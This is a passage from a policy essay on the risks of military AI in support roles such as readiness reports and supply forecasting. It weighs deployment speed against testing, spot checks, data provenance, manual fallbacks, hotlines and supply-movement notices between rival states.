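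The strategy's case for speed is that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Rivals will not wait, newer models are generally more capable, and soldiers can report problems within days of getting a tool.

Delaying a new model also has drawbacks in ordinary support work, because old models make mistakes too. Suppose a headquarters produces 1,000 AI summaries of readiness reports a day. The old model leaves out an important shortage in 8 per cent of them, and a new one would do so in 4 per cent. Keeping the old model for two months while testing the new one would produce about 2,400 more bad summaries than switching immediately. But those errors would probably be scattered across many units. A common-mode error in the new model, such as omitting every shortage of one kind of shell, could do more harm even if it affected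 fewer summaries.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers deserved to be removed, but they argue that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to test what it adopts. Generative models change constantly, so one test before deployment is not enough. In May the department went from one to eight AI companies cleared for its most secret networks, without a matching increase in testing staff or facilities. They argue that rushed testing can slow adoption, since soldiers stop using a tool that fails in ways nobody warned them about. The strategy's priority projects also missed their July deadline for first demonstrations, which suggests that rules were not the only obstacle.

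Kane and Chaudhry also criticise NSPM-11 for neither naming an office to provide assurance nor funding the work. They are partly right. The memorandum names officials to write testing methods, but its public text does not say who would test a particular maintenance tool. They also say the memorandum sets a one-month deadline for deploying new models, but its public text contains no such deadline. The 30-day target comes from the January strategy.

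US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter about the planned update of Directive 3000.09 that foreign adversaries could manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to trigger incidents. He was writing about weapons and friendly fire, but an adversary could exploit a poorly tested supply model in the same way.

Thirty days may be enough for some tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a model omits shortages from fewer than 1 per cent of its summaries, testers need about 300 varied cases with no omissions. A computer could run those in an afternoon. Preparing test reports with verified answers takes longer, but an army could do this once and reuse the set, kept secret, for each new model. A month is much too short to learn how a forecast performs in demanding conditions, or whether tired officers notice its mistakes. The 30-day target therefore seems reasonable for replacing the model in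 a tool that already has a good test set, but much less so for a new tool or one whose tests the board has waived.

Separate guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Better programming would prevent some faults, but sound code can still produce a wrong forecast from bad data.

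### Why two checks may be little better than one

Suppose two officers check a readiness figure, and each misses an error 1 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the error once in 10,000 cases. If all their mistakes come from a source they share, both will miss it about once in 100 cases.

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose the shared source is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and the rest of each officer's 1 per cent error rate comes from unrelated mistakes. Both officers will then miss the error about once in 925 cases, more than ten times as often as independent checkers would. Adding a third officer who used the same source would only reduce this to about once in 1,000.

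The Pentagon is moving towards shared data sources. *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a plan to rebuild Advana, the Pentagon's central data-analysis system, around a single War Data Platform. Standard data should make audits easier, but if two offices confirm a truck count on the same platform, the second check is not independent of the first.

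### Safeguards inside an armed force

Physical spot checks provide evidence of the equipment's condition that is independent of the software. An inspector picks vehicles at random, including some that the software lists as healthy, since any faults it missed will be among those. The inspector tests them against an agreed standard and compares the results with the software's display. If the display shows 90 per cent of trucks working, about 18 out of 20 should pass.

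Suppose headquarters investigates whenever 15 or fewer of the 20 sampled trucks pass. If the display is right, chance alone will trigger an investigation about 4 per cent of the time. If only 60 per cent of the trucks actually work, the check will trigger one about 95 per cent of the time. At three hours a truck, the check would take 60 hours of a mechanic's time, and a fleet ten times as large would need about the same sample. A joint inspection of the Bradleys sent to Europe is good evidence that inspections find what reports miss, but it exposed the vehicles' condition only after the brigade had handed them over.

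**Showing uncertainty and data age** takes less labour. The software stores the time of each count, calculates a range for each forecast, and stops treating old counts as current. In the earlier example of three battalions with 100 trucks each, a display with a seven-day limit would show 180 of 200 trucks working and one battalion's 100 trucks with no recent count, instead of 270 of 300 working, so an officer would know which battalion to call.

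A readiness display that shows the age of its data and a range of values is more cluttered, and it may slow a decision while someone calls the battalion. A commander may also treat a wide range as an excuse to pick the number that suits the plan. The evidence that such displays help is indirect. In the aircraft identification experiment, West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as well tested, so they used information about reliability. No published experiment appears to have tested whether officers make better decisions when a readiness display shows the age of its data.

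**Records of data origin** show which sensor, person or software version produced an entry, and which other figures depend on it. If a software update wrongly marked hundreds of engines as worn, staff could find everything calculated with that version, withdraw it, and warn anyone who had ordered parts because of it. The records would also show when three apparent signs of a shortage all came from one maintenance count.

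These records are hard to add to old databases and paper logs, and a spy who stole them would learn which database to corrupt for the greatest effect. The records also cannot show that the original entry was true. Most of the evidence for keeping them comes from the harm done when they were missing. The American services could not tell which parts mechanics had removed because of a forecast, and Moscow could not tell which RYAN reports had come from a newspaper.

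**Tests under wartime conditions** address distribution shift. Testers can withhold records of the most demanding exercises from a model's training data, then check its forecasts against them. Next, they can damage the data as a war would, by deleting a third of the reports, delaying others and adding repairs made with salvaged parts. They record whether the fleet count is too high or too low, and set limits beyond which the display warns that the model is in untested conditions.

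In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) explain why the Pentagon's usual nine-point scale for technological maturity can overstate an AI model's readiness. A model can reach level 7 by working in one realistic demonstration and still fail on unfamiliar data. They propose five extra criteria, which are alignment with commanders' goals, evidence of reliability, governance, data quality and the readiness of users. The systems they have in mind include those that predict maintenance needs.

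Under the proposed framework, an AI may need thousands of test cases where safety is at stake, which adds cost and delay. No trial has shown that the framework prevents failures. The experiments on engine data do show that harder tests find more problems, since a defence that stopped nearly all simple attacks failed against most gradual ones. But no exercise fully reproduces a war, so a pass should give less confidence than it may seem to justify.

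**A manual fallback** lets a unit keep working without the software. The unit decides in advance who may switch to it and on what evidence, keeps recent records that do not depend on the network, and practises using the fallback. A useful exercise would be to turn off the supply system for two days and measure how long staff take to produce a reliable fuel count by telephone.

F-35 maintainers showed that separate records can work as a fallback when they kept their own spreadsheets alongside ALIS, though this took one base thousands of hours a year. People are unlikely to switch to the fallback while the system shows a plausible figure, so a failed spot check would be a sensible trigger.

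### Explaining a movement to a rival

States can use confidence-building measures to reassure a neighbour that has already seen the trucks, which none of these safeguards would do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that such measures reduce danger through openness and cooperation, while traditional arms control relies on agreed limits.

The simplest safeguard is a hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in 1963, after slow communications had added to the danger of the Cuban missile crisis. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that US carrier aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought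 the United States was joining the war.

A hotline costs little, but both governments must be willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. India and Pakistan had a military hotline when an Indian missile crossed into Pakistan in 2022, but India is not known to have used it to explain promptly what had happened. The caller must also know what happened. If software triggered a shipment, good records of where its data came from could help a government find the reason in an hour instead of a week.

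Advance notice of a missile launch can prevent alarm. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. That agreement did not cover cruise missiles like the one India fired by accident in 2022, and governments cannot give notice of accidental launches.

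Notice also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message did not get to the Russian radar crews. The crews reported a possible missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin before it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

The Vienna Document of 2011, an agreement among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, requires 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops. A state can also ask another to explain unusual military activity and should get an answer within 48 hours. Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022, but Russia did not provide an explanation. The agreement could not stop Russia from invading, but Russia's silence gave Ukraine's allies another reason to worry.

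Such agreements mostly cover troops, heavy weapons and missiles, so they usually wouldn't apply to a surge of ammunition or spare parts. States could add a rule for supplies. For example, two neighbours might agree to report any delivery to a border area that exceeded three times the monthly average. Each report could give the general purpose and expected end date but leave out the exact cargo and route.

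The effect would depend on how honestly and how often states gave notice. Suppose analysts who see a surge put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. Suppose also that a peaceful neighbour announces 90 per cent of its surges, while a neighbour planning an attack sends a false notice 30 per cent of the time. Receiving a notice would then lower the analysts' estimate to about 8 per cent, and receiving none would raise it to about 64 per cent.

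That second number is a serious problem for support-function AI because a government cannot announce a surge it has not noticed. Shipments caused by software errors are therefore especially likely to go unannounced, and a notification system could make an innocent mistake look worse than it would without one. States would need a way to explain late notices, like the Vienna Document's 48-hour procedure, and software that alerts staff whenever its own orders cross the agreed threshold.

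Military planners object strongly to any such scheme because notice exposes their plans. A rival could learn from it which depot to attack, or that a tank fleet urgently needs gearboxes. An attacker could also use notices as cover, much as Russia described its movements into Belarus in early 2022 as an exercise. Satellites already show many large convoys, so announcing one may reveal little. The reason for a convoy is harder to see from above, which makes an explanation valuable to the rival, but the reason is also what a government most wants to keep secret. A state that expects a war soon will probably refuse, and an agreement made in calm years would have a better chance.

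Supply notices would be easier to check than promises about software. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No similar instrument can show whether a planning model is safe, but satellite images can show how many trucks there are and whether they leave at the time given in the notice.

American strategy could make such notices less convincing. Project Grant, one of the January strategy's priority projects, aims to replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure". If a rival expects American forces to move to send a message, it has more reason to see a movement caused by a software error as a threat.

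*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with concrete goals that states can reach soon. Extending an existing exercise notice or hotline procedure to cover unusual supply movements would fit that advice better than negotiating a new treaty. States would not have to agree on what counts as AI, because a neighbour needs the same explanation whether a person or a program ordered the movement.
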